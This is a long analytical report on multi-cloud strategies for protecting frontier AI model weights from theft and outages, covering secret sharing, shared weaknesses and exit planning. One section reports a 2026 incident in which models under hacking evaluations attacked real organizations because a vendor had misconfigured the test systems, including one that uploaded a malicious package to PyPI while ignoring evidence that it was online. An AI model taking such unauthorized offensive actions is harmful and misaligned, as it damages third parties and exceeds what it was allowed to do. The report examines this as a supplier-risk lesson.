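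In the simplest case, any two of three pieces are enough to recover the secret. The developer chooses a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each provider one point on it. Two points determine a line, so any two providers can work out where it crosses the axis. A single provider can't, because a line can be drawn from its point to every possible secret.

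Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, to make every secret equally likely. If the secret is 7, the random slope is 3 and the prime is 11, the line gives 10, 13 and 16, and the three pieces are their remainders, 10, 2 and 5. Someone who holds only the 2 learns nothing about the 7. For larger values of k, a curve replaces the line. The owner can also periodically issue new pieces for the same secret, so that a thief can't combine a piece stolen this year with one stolen last year.

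*DEPSKY* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2011) describes a storage system built on this idea, using four commercial clouds: Amazon S3, Windows Azure, Nirvanix and Rackspace. The software encrypts a file with a random key and cuts the encrypted file into four blocks, any two of which can restore it. It splits the key in the same way and sends each cloud one block and one piece of the key. It also stores signed hashes so that a reader can detect a block that a cloud has corrupted. The design needs 3f + 1 clouds to withstand f bad ones, where "bad" includes clouds that lose, alter or leak data, so a system with four clouds can tolerate one bad cloud.

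To test DepSky, Bessani and colleagues ran programs on eight machines on four continents for about four weeks in September and October 2010. The programs read files of up to 10 megabytes from each cloud separately and through DepSky. They made about 60,000 reads through the encrypted version of DepSky. Every read succeeded at seven of the eight locations, and 99.98 percent succeeded in Brazil. Each of the four clouds, when used alone, failed some reads from at least one location. The lowest success rate was 95.4 percent, for reads from Azure in New Zealand. Because each block is half the size of the file, DepSky cost about twice as much as storing the file in one cloud, while keeping full copies in all four clouds would cost roughly four times as much.

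These experiments are good evidence on availability and cost. They don't test secrecy, since nobody tried to break in. But secrecy depends on mathematics and on the assumption that no attacker gets into two clouds.

With the earlier illustrative numbers, a thief who has to breach two of four providers has a 0.23 percent chance of success, compared with 2 percent for a single provider and 7.8 percent for a full copy at each of four providers. The chance of long outages at two or more of the four, which is more than DepSky is guaranteed to survive, is 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent when relying on a single provider. So for stored data, using several providers can improve both secrecy and availability. A frontier developer could easily afford to double the storage, because a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, and storing that costs very little compared with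 the chips that run the model.

### Running a model that no provider can read

DepSky's clouds only store data, and a computer the owner trusts puts the pieces back together. But a model has to run on the provider's own chips, which normally need the whole set of weights. Splitting data across providers therefore protects backups, training checkpoints and encryption keys, but it doesn't protect the weights from a thief who reaches the machines that answer customers' requests.

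Cryptographers have tried to get around this by computing on the pieces directly. Each provider holds a share of every weight. The providers can add numbers independently, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them, and a language model does an enormous amount of both. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts one such system at about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Zhou and colleagues reviewed eight systems of this general kind, and only two had run a model even that large.

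Newer systems are faster, though on very small models. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processed 128 tokens with GPT-2, a model from 2019, in about 1.1 seconds using two graphics processors. The processors exchanged 0.8 gigabytes and needed 12 gigabytes of single-use key material prepared in advance. By default, the system treats the weights as public and hides only the customer's input, so the test doesn't show the overhead of hiding the weights.

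Distance slows the computation further, and separate providers are usually far apart. For a somewhat larger model, BERT-large, Ma and colleagues measured 3.0 seconds in their own setup and projected 23 seconds over a long-distance network. In tests with small models on a laptop, with no network involved, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that computing on shares still took about 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary computing.

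Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it to get a model with 8 billion weights to its first token of output in 43 seconds, an impressive result. In this design, the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the encryption protects the customer's data from the cloud provider but not the developer's weights.

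Another approach is to give each provider a different part of the model. In *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a trusted party hands most of the computation to an untrusted one and keeps the rest, so that the untrusted party shouldn't be able to recover the model with much less effort than training it again. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) divides a model by layers among many participants, so that no one ever holds all of it. It also guards against thieves who collect the parts one at a time. Every 30 seconds, the system multiplies the end of one part by a random matrix and the start of the next by its inverse. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but parts copied at different times no longer fit together.

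This added about 3 percent to response times and 10 percent to memory use. A thief who combined mismatched parts still had to use at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. Long and colleagues also describe a shortcut. If the same input passes through the model on both dates, a thief who sees the intermediate results can work out how to realign the parts. They consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but a public chatbot would need the defense because anyone can send it the same prompt twice.

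The experiments used models of up to about a billion weights, simulated on one machine. Across real providers, each token would have to travel from company to company. Unlike keeping full copies, dividing a model this way makes theft less likely and outages more likely with each added provider. If four providers each hold a different quarter, a thief must breach all four, and at 2 percent each the chance of that is less than one in a million. But the model stops whenever any one provider does, so the chance of losing the service to a long outage rises to 18.5 percent. The developer could keep spare copies of each part elsewhere, but that would give the thief more places to look.

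For weights in use, protective hardware is the more realistic choice at present. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which such hardware slowed the work by less than 7 percent. The protection has gaps, however. According to *CloakLM* (2026), confidential computing guards a graphics processor's memory with access controls but does not encrypt its contents. Protective hardware also works equally well with one provider or four, so it isn't a reason to use several. Secret sharing is a reason to do so, but only for stored files and keys.

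### What breach records can and cannot settle

The public record of past breaches is too patchy to replace the invented 2 percent with a real number for each provider. The Atlantic Council notes that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws in their services that customers don't have to fix themselves. In 2024, Microsoft and Google said they would publish standard identifiers for the critical ones, but this leaves out less severe flaws, and the companies have some discretion in judging severity. A provider that has published more flaws than its rivals may therefore just be more candid.

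Flaws without an identifier also can't enter the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Breaches can stay hidden too. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example of how a company can avoid being open with customers when no rule requires openness. In early 2025, the US government dissolved one of the few bodies that investigated breaches in depth, the review board that had examined the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online.

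The same brief takes the attack-surface objection as a premise but gives no breach rates for companies that use one, two or four clouds, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

Complexity is most likely to cause harm by spreading a security team too thin. Each cloud has its own account system, logs and default settings, and an engineer who knows one well may misconfigure another. In that case, a new provider makes the existing ones riskier too. If adding a fourth provider raised the risk at each of the four from 2 to 2.5 percent, the chance of theft would be 9.6 percent instead of 7.8. This should be less of a problem for a developer that runs the same protections everywhere, as Anthropic says it does.

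Comparing breach rates at companies that use several clouds with those at companies that use one could easily mislead. Large companies tend to use more clouds. They also have more worth stealing and may be better at noticing a break-in, so they would report more breaches even if extra clouds did no harm. Ordinary businesses usually put different applications in different clouds, and very few keep the same highly valuable file in all of them. A survey may also count a leaked customer list and a stolen trade secret as one breach each. Companies that sell tools for managing or securing several clouds produce many of these surveys, and they have an interest in finding that the job is difficult.

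A board member or regulator can get better evidence by asking the developer for the number of security incidents at each provider, how long each provider took to fix serious flaws, and the results when the developer hired testers to break in. Testing four providers this way won't yield a precise probability, but if the testers reached the weights at only one, the board knows which provider to deal with first.

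### Adding a provider and replacing one

"Moving to several clouds" can mean adding providers or replacing them, though people often argue about it as a single step. Adding a provider while keeping the old ones can only raise the chance of theft, unless the change makes the existing providers safer. Replacing a weak provider with a better one can lower that chance a great deal. The table starts from the earlier example of three providers at 1 percent and one at 10 percent.

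| What the developer does | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 12.7% |
| Adds a fifth provider at 1% | 13.5% |
| Gets the weak provider to halve its risk | 7.8% |
| Replaces the weak provider with one at 1% | 3.9% |
| Drops the weak provider | 3.0% |

A developer can therefore end up with more providers and less risk. If it replaces one provider that has a 10 percent chance of theft with four that each have a 2 percent chance, its overall chance of theft falls from 10 to 7.8 percent. Moving to only one of the four would reduce it to 2 percent, if the developer could tolerate the outages.

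Replacing one provider with another removes the old provider's risk only once that provider's copies of the weights are deleted. During the move, both providers hold the weights and both risks apply, and a forgotten backup can prolong the old risk for years. Since 2025, OpenAI has mostly added providers rather than replacing them. Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models and keeps its license, so OpenAI probably still runs whatever risk of theft it ran with Azure alone.

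## Finding the weaknesses that providers share

If four providers each have a 5 percent chance of a long outage in a year, the chance of losing all four is about 6 in a million, but only if they fail independently. However, they buy many of the same parts and use some of the same contractors, and the developer uses its own software and logins at all of them, so one fault in any of these could affect several providers at once.

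### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose that, besides each provider's own 5 percent, there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of an event that stops all of them. If s is the chance of that event, the chance of losing everything becomes:

s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

| Providers | Chance of losing all, no shared cause | Chance of losing all, 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.5% |
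| 2 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

With four providers, the risk rises from 0.0006 percent to about 0.5 percent, and adding more providers can't bring it below that. A second provider still reduces the risk by almost as much as before. After that, the developer gains more by looking for shared weaknesses. Halving the shared risk removes 0.25 percentage points, slightly more than adding a third provider would, and doesn't create another copy of the weights to steal.

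The 0.5 percent and the 5 percent are both invented. But a figure like 6 in a million deserves particular suspicion, because an event that unlikely would happen about once in 160,000 years, so nobody could ever check the figure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, raised this problem for software that lives depend on. They argued that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. A board given such a small number should ask what assumptions about shared causes went into it.

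Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the risk of theft. Suppose each provider still has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights, but part of that chance comes from something that would expose every copy, such as a thief stealing the login of a developer's administrator. The larger the shared part, the less each new provider adds to the total risk of theft.

| How much of the 2% is shared | 1 provider | 2 providers | 4 providers |
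|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Half | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Three quarters | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| All | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If providers shared all the risk of theft, adding a fourth would not raise the chance of theft. It would also do little against outages if their causes were shared, but theft and outages can have different causes. A stolen login may work at every provider, while a fire or power failure usually affects one site. When theft risks are mostly shared and outage risks are mostly separate, using another provider gives a developer most of the protection against outages while adding little risk of theft.

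A developer may keep different models at different providers so that one break-in exposes only some of them. Shared weaknesses undermine this protection, because a thief with a login that works at every provider can take all the models.

### What the providers have in common

Nvidia's software is the clearest example. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, sealed packages that keep programs apart on the same machine. The Nvidia Container Toolkit lets those programs use Nvidia's chips. In July 2025, news broke of a flaw in the toolkit with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). *NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, describes how a malicious container could break out and take full control of the host machine. Nvidia's advisory listed data tampering, disclosure of information and denial of service among the possible effects,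 so this one flaw threatened integrity, confidentiality and availability. The toolkit had two other serious flaws in the previous year.

An attacker first had to run a container on the machine, which is much harder if the developer has the machine to itself. Each provider also installs fixes on its own schedule, so a flaw is no longer common to all of them once some have patched it. It's therefore worth asking every provider when it fixed this flaw.

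Several providers can also use the same firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a server. Many server manufacturers use MegaRAC, remote-management firmware from the American company AMI. One MegaRAC flaw let an outsider skip the login and take over a server. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were already using. The largest cloud companies design many of their own servers, so such flaws may matter more for smaller providers that buy from the same few manufacturers.

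Shared processor designs are harder to avoid. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a way for one program to read another's memory by exploiting how processors run instructions before confirming they are needed. It affected chips from Intel and AMD and designs from Arm. Nearly all cloud servers run on these, so a customer could not have escaped Spectre by changing providers.

US law also applies to nearly all of these companies. The export control of June 2026, after which Anthropic took two models offline, was a problem for Anthropic no matter which providers it rented machines from.

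The most obvious weakness that providers share is the developer itself. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its designs, but reportedly didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. The attack didn't go through a cloud provider, so the number of providers would have made no difference. Login systems are a particular worry. Later that year, thieves stole files from Okta, a company that runs logins for other businesses, and used them to hijack sessions at five of its customers. If a developer's engineers use one login system to reach every cloud, a thief who breaks into that system may not need to attack any provider.

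### One testing vendor and four developers

Contractors are the easiest shared weakness to overlook. Irregular, a security company, tests how well AI models can hack. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test systems should have been offline, but Irregular had misconfigured them, and models that took the task for an exercise attacked real organizations.

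Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed theirs by August 6. OpenAI's model attacked a website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability at another company. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

Irregular told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the three developers' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", although these announcements had looked like developers losing control of their models independently. It would not say whether other clients had the problem. Six weeks later Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then said it had told all the affected developers in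 late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

Irregular's mistake removed the same safeguard for all four developers, but what happened next depended partly on the model. Constantin is therefore only partly right to argue that the problem was managing a supplier rather than what the models can do. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been offline, but it also found that its models had been reckless and had ignored evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the tests with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often, while Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

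Irregular was not to blame for every AI hacking incident that summer. Martin notes that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 had different causes.

No one has reported any theft of weights through Irregular, and the contractor served several developers, not several cloud providers of one developer. But the case shows how a shared cause can stay hidden. An inventory of cloud contracts would not list a testing company. Each client saw its own incidents, and the public could not compare all four until September.

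A client could miss some incidents even if it was looking for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that search had not covered. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If the January incident came from the same misconfiguration, the fault lasted about six months.

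A developer is in the best position to spot a contractor that its providers share, because it can ask each provider which outside companies have staff who can enter its buildings or administer its machines. A provider doesn't know which contractors its competitors use.

### Whether separate designs fail separately

Nobody seems to have measured how often cloud providers fail together. Software researchers have studied a similar question since the 1970s, when they proposed *N*-version programming. Several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

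The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

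Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. The actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), which compares this experiment with a recent repeat.

Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004 percent of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. But if failures had been independent, simple multiplication would give a rate of about 0.00015 percent, and the actual rate was more than 20 times that.

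Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had pioneered the method, and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual student programming. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote fails when most of the programs go wrong on the same input, whatever the reason, so counting identical faults is the wrong test. Many of the faults that made programs in their experiment fail together looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the code. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which found that those programs did not fail independently either. In that study,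 taking a vote among three programs cut the failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent.

Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, and their point about unrelated faults applies to clouds. A surge in demand, for example, can take down two providers with entirely different software in the same week by overwhelming a different weak spot in each.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs from different models and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, mostly because they used the wrong circle in a geometry calculation.

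Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131. But much of that gain came from one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Using several versions protected well against one unusually bad version, but much less against a mistake that many of them made. Using several cloud providers probably gives a developer the same kind of protection.

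### What operating systems show about attacks

These experiments used random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for weak points. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) studied security flaws directly. They wanted to know whether a group of machines that can keep working after losing one should run different operating systems. They took 1,887 vulnerabilities reported in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2010 and counted how many each pair of systems shared.

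Closely related operating systems shared many flaws. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 had 253 in common, while NetBSD and Ubuntu had none. After Garcia and colleagues excluded flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit remotely, more than half of the 55 pairs of operating systems shared at most one.

They also checked whether old data could guide the choice of operating systems. Based on reports up to 2005, the most diverse group of four was Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Over the next five years, only one flaw affected two of those systems. Four copies of Debian, the best choice for identical machines, would have shared nine flaws.

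*Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013) extended the data to 2011 and counted how many operating systems each shared flaw affected. Of these flaws, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three, four affected four, two affected five and one affected six. The three most widespread were in the software for basic internet protocols, which any connected machine needs. Cloud providers depend on the same protocols, so they could share such a flaw even if they ran different operating systems.

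Garcia and colleagues counted reported flaws, not break-ins. An attacker might need a different tool for each system even where the systems share a flaw, and some reports probably omit affected systems. Still, their study is the best evidence that choosing dissimilar suppliers can greatly reduce shared weaknesses.

Diversity made it much harder to break into all four machines, but the same data suggest that it made theft much easier. Between 1994 and 2010, Debian had 25 remote, non-application flaws. The four dissimilar systems had about 290 between them, mainly because Windows 2003 and Solaris had more than 100 each. If each machine held a full copy of a secret, a thief would need to break into only one, and would have more than ten times as many flaws to exploit in the diverse group as in four copies of Debian.

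### The monoculture dispute

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that a single attack could disrupt critical infrastructure because so many computers ran Microsoft's software. "The goal must be to break the monoculture," they wrote (quoted in Windley, 2003, *The Cost of Principle*). Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake after the report appeared. Three years later he claimed "total vindication," according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

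One objection was that diversity costs money that companies could spend on defending the systems they already have. Weimer (2003), replying on a security mailing list a few days after the report, pointed out that most companies with uniform systems had taken no countermeasures against recent malware. Weimer wanted them to defend those systems properly first, and doubted that many could afford the staff to run several kinds. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later moved some way toward this view. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought diversity important, but thought it "even more important" to invest in the survival of existing infrastructure.

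Geer and colleagues were worried about a whole society, which can cope if an attack disables some of its computers and leaves the rest running. Their argument therefore supports using several providers for availability but not for secrecy. Weimer's objection applies to both availability and secrecy if a second cloud gives the developer's security team more work than it can handle.

### Different chips or different landlords

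A developer can vary its suppliers by renting the same Nvidia chips from several companies or by using several kinds of chip. The two approaches protect against different problems. In the table, "helps" means that some of the developer's copies would keep running and stay free of tampering.

| What goes wrong | Different landlords, same chips | Different chips, same landlord |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Nvidia's drivers or container software | Little help | Helps |
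| A corrupt or careless employee at a provider | Helps | Little help |
| A fault in a provider's network or account system | Helps | Little help |
| A flaw in ordinary processors or internet protocols | Little help | Little help |
| Theft of a developer's administrator login | Little help | Little help |

Using different cloud providers probably gives more independence against outages than using different types of AI chip. Amazon's large outage in October 2025 began with a fault in its internal system for looking up network addresses, and Microsoft's outage nine days later began with a faulty configuration change. Neither was related to the type of AI chip. But two providers are less independent than they look if they rent space in the same building or draw power from the same substation.

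Using different chips helps more against faults and tampering in the software closest to the model. In August 2025, Anthropic changed how Claude picks its next word, which triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs, the program that translates code for those chips. Some of Claude's answers got worse. The copies of Claude on Trainium and Nvidia chips use other compilers, so they didn't have the bug. But a developer that used only TPUs would have had one compiler to check instead of three.

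Anthropic gets both kinds of variety, because its main providers supply different chips. OpenAI depends more heavily on Nvidia, so a serious flaw in Nvidia's software could affect more of its capacity at once.

The advanced chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon share some weaknesses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all three. A disruption there would leave installed machines running but could cut off every provider's supply of new ones. The chips also sit in servers with ordinary processors, and a flaw like Spectre in those processors could affect more than one provider.

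Using different chips also makes the developer depend more on its own software. Anthropic needs its router to divide work among chips and clouds, so a bad router update could stop Claude everywhere even if every provider was working normally. An assessor should ask whether each site can keep serving customers without the router, and whether Anthropic tries updates at one provider before installing them at the others.

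## Testing whether the developer could leave a compromised provider

Using several providers gives a developer an alternative after a break-in only if it can move its work there. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added providers while keeping their large existing ones, so their recent history doesn't settle whether they could leave one.

Leaving a compromised provider takes seven steps: learning of the compromise, judging how far it goes, revoking credentials, deleting the weights and confirming the deletion, moving inference, moving training, and settling the contract. A delay at one step can hold up the rest.

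### From the first warning to the last copy

The developer can't start leaving a compromised provider until it knows about the break-in. The provider's managers have reasons to delay telling anyone, since they want to be sure of the facts and may lose customers over the news. They may also not know about the break-in themselves. A customer was the first to notice the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online. A contract can shorten the delay by requiring the provider to report any suspected compromise within a day or so. If the contract covers only confirmed break-ins, the provider can spend weeks confirming one before it has to report it.

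The developer then has to work out what the attackers control. If they stole one engineer's password, changing it and checking what the attackers opened may be enough, and leaving the provider would be an expensive overreaction. If they control the provider's own administrator accounts, they may be able to read every customer's storage and edit the logs that would reveal it. A developer that relies on the provider's logs can't confidently tell these cases apart. It needs its own copy, so its systems should send each log entry to storage outside the provider as they write it.

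Revoking credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let people and programs in, can take only hours if the engineers have practiced it. The most urgent to revoke are keys stored at the compromised provider that also work elsewhere, such as those a router needs to send jobs to other clouds. Engineers may hesitate because cancelling a key can stop a service that nobody realized depended on it. The developer should also stop sending new models to the provider at this point. This takes little effort and, as the timeline below shows, may matter more than the rest of the exit.

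A developer can easily delete its weights from machines it rents and runs itself, although the provider's backups may still contain copies. If the provider runs the service, the weights may be stored in the provider's accounts, and then the developer can only ask the provider to delete them. A license can rule out deletion altogether. For example, if Microsoft has its own copies of OpenAI's models, OpenAI may have no right to make Microsoft delete them while the license lasts.

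Confirming deletion is harder, since nobody can search every disk a provider owns. One solution is to encrypt all stored weights from the start and keep the key outside the provider. Destroying the key makes every remaining copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This doesn't help if the thief took the key too, or copied the weights from the memory of a running machine. Before deleting anything, the developer should save the logs and disk images that investigators will need.

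### How much work the other providers could take

The model itself is easy to move, since an ordinary data-center link of 10 gigabits per second can carry a trillion weights in under half an hour. The developer should load it from a clean copy stored elsewhere, because the attackers may have altered the compromised provider's copy. This also avoids any egress limit at that provider, a cap on outgoing data that would slow an evacuation as much as it slows thieves.

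Finding enough chips is a bigger problem. Suppose four providers supply 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent of a developer's capacity, and the developer is using 90 percent of each. If it leaves the largest, it has to move work that was using 40.5 percent of its original total capacity, but the spare capacity at the other three is only 5.5 percent of that total.

| Provider it leaves | Work that has to move | Spare capacity elsewhere | Share of that work the others can take |
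|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40.5 | 5.5 | 14% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 100% |

This developer can leave its smallest provider without cutting back its work. If it leaves the largest, the other providers have no room for 35 points of work, or 39 percent of the total. A developer can leave a provider without cutting back only if the share of capacity it uses is no higher than the share the other providers hold. To leave its largest provider, which holds 45 percent, without cutting back, this developer would have to use no more than 55 percent of its capacity. Doing the same work at that level would take about 164 points of capacity, or 64 percent more than it has. With four equal providers, it would need only 20 percent more.

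Hardly any developer will keep that many chips idle during a shortage, but a developer could choose which work to stop. If 30 of the 90 points of work in the example serve customers (a larger share than at Anthropic) and the other 60 are research, the three remaining providers can run all the customer work and 25 points of research. The developer would lose more than half of its research computing, but its customers might barely notice.

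This works only if the developer has decided in advance whose research stops, and if the remaining machines can run the models that customers use. If the developer limits customers' usage instead of stopping research, it may lose them. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

The developer could also buy replacement capacity. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that a rich buyer can find a lot of it quickly, but that it is expensive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity Anthropic bought helped push its computing costs from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. According to the prospectus, the loss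 came mainly from this capacity and from $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

But SpaceX probably sells most or all of that capacity, and if it were the compromised provider, Anthropic would have to find another seller of the same size. A contract with a newer supplier may not help in time because, as Morningstar's analyst points out, contracted capacity is different from capacity that already has power and permits.

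Training is harder to move than inference. The chips in a large training run have to be connected to one another, so spare machines scattered over three providers can't run it, even if there are enough of them. Training also involves more data, and unless the developer already keeps a second copy, moving five petabytes over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take more than four days. If the new site uses a different kind of chip, engineers may have to adapt the software and check that the run continues properly. A developer would probably pause the run and restart it from a saved state weeks later.

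### Running one model on three kinds of chip

The capacity example assumes that any provider can run any of the developer's models. Anthropic comes close to this, since it aims for Claude's answers to be equally good on Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes in unusual detail how this can go wrong. Three bugs, including the fault in the TPU compiler, made some of Claude's answers worse that August and September.

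| Bug | Began | Fixed | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long prompts | August 5 | September 4 to 16, and later on Bedrock | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Vertex AI |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai in answers to English questions | August 25 | September 2 | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |
| A compiler fault disturbed the choice of the next word | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |

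Some of this supports using several platforms. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were unaffected by two of the three bugs and rarely affected by the third. In its worst hour, that bug affected 16 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. The figure never passed 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. A customer with access to both Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI could have avoided almost all of the trouble by switching to Vertex AI.

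The postmortem is less encouraging about how quickly a developer would notice a problem. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Someone who had tampered with a model would try to avoid the complaints that these accidental bugs in Anthropic's own software caused.

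The bugs also suggest that an emergency move could cause faults. The first bug affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much worse. The compiler fault appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. Leaving a provider would change the load at every remaining site far more than any routine adjustment, so it could easily expose similar hidden bugs. Anthropic says that every infrastructure change needs careful checking on all platforms, but a developer would have little time for that during an emergency exit.

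Anthropic released its fix for the first bug on September 4 but didn't finish installing it across its own service and Vertex AI until September 16. Work on Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem came out. Anthropic would surely move faster after a break-in, but an assessor should be skeptical of a plan to complete every change within a day.

### How fast work moved in the outages of 2026

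Large outages also show how quickly customers can move, although none of those below forced a customer to leave its provider for good. In March, drone strikes damaged several of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more drone activity disrupted the region weeks later and forced customers to move their work to other Amazon data centers. Some customers were evidently still using the region weeks after the first strikes, even though they only had to make the easiest kind of move, to sites with the same provider, account system and chips.

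In October, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail separately. A mistake in the control software kept the backup from taking over properly, disrupting services for about six hours. The businesses affected included HSBC, Lloyds and Royal Mail. The outage also affected Revolut, a bank with 1.3 million customers in Switzerland alone, as Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026) reported. Some of the banks' services failed even though banks have strong reasons to prepare for such an outage and the other two zones were still running.

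Microsoft's outage in November lasted longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* that after 12 hours it had reached 74 countries and Microsoft had no lasting fix. Haranas reports that it lasted more than 24 hours in total and attributes it to a server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and capacity that was already low for another reason. The outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, but a Chinese news report, 张 (2026), *微软多项服务发生大面积宕机 持续中断数小时*, specifies that it hit connecting components their AI services use, so it is not evidence that models running on Azure stopped.

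Many of Microsoft's customers waited, and one reseller told Haranas that companies "could not function" in the meantime. Waiting is often sensible in an outage, because the provider will probably fix the problem before a customer could finish moving. These cases may therefore understate how fast a determined developer could move. A developer can't wait out a compromise in the same way, since the attackers may stay until somebody removes them. But if firms with money and strong reasons to hurry didn't move in six or even 24 hours, a developer that promises to do so should be able to show that it has rehearsed the move.

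### What a late exit still protects

Suppose a thief copies the weights on day 0, the developer finds out on day 60, and it finishes leaving the provider on day 150. Leaving can protect only models made after the theft. If the developer finishes a new model every 90 days and the thief keeps access to whatever the provider holds, the outcome depends on what the developer does on day 60.

| What the developer does | New models the thief can take by day 400 |
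|---|---|
| Has one provider and needs until day 400 to leave | Four (days 90, 180, 270 and 360) |
| Has several providers, leaves by day 150, and keeps loading new models until then | One (day 90) |
| Has several providers and sends no new models to the compromised one after day 60 | None |

In this example, having another provider to move to saves three or four models from theft. Most of that benefit comes from running the new model elsewhere, which the developer can do on day 60. The old model can stay at the compromised provider for another 90 days because the thief already has it. A developer with only one provider can also withhold new models from it, but then the developer can't use them.

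This could fail for two reasons. If the compromised provider was training the day-90 model, the attackers may already have a partly finished copy. The old model is also safe to leave running only if somebody checks it for tampering and keeps customers' data away from the attackers, which may be impossible if the attackers control the machines.

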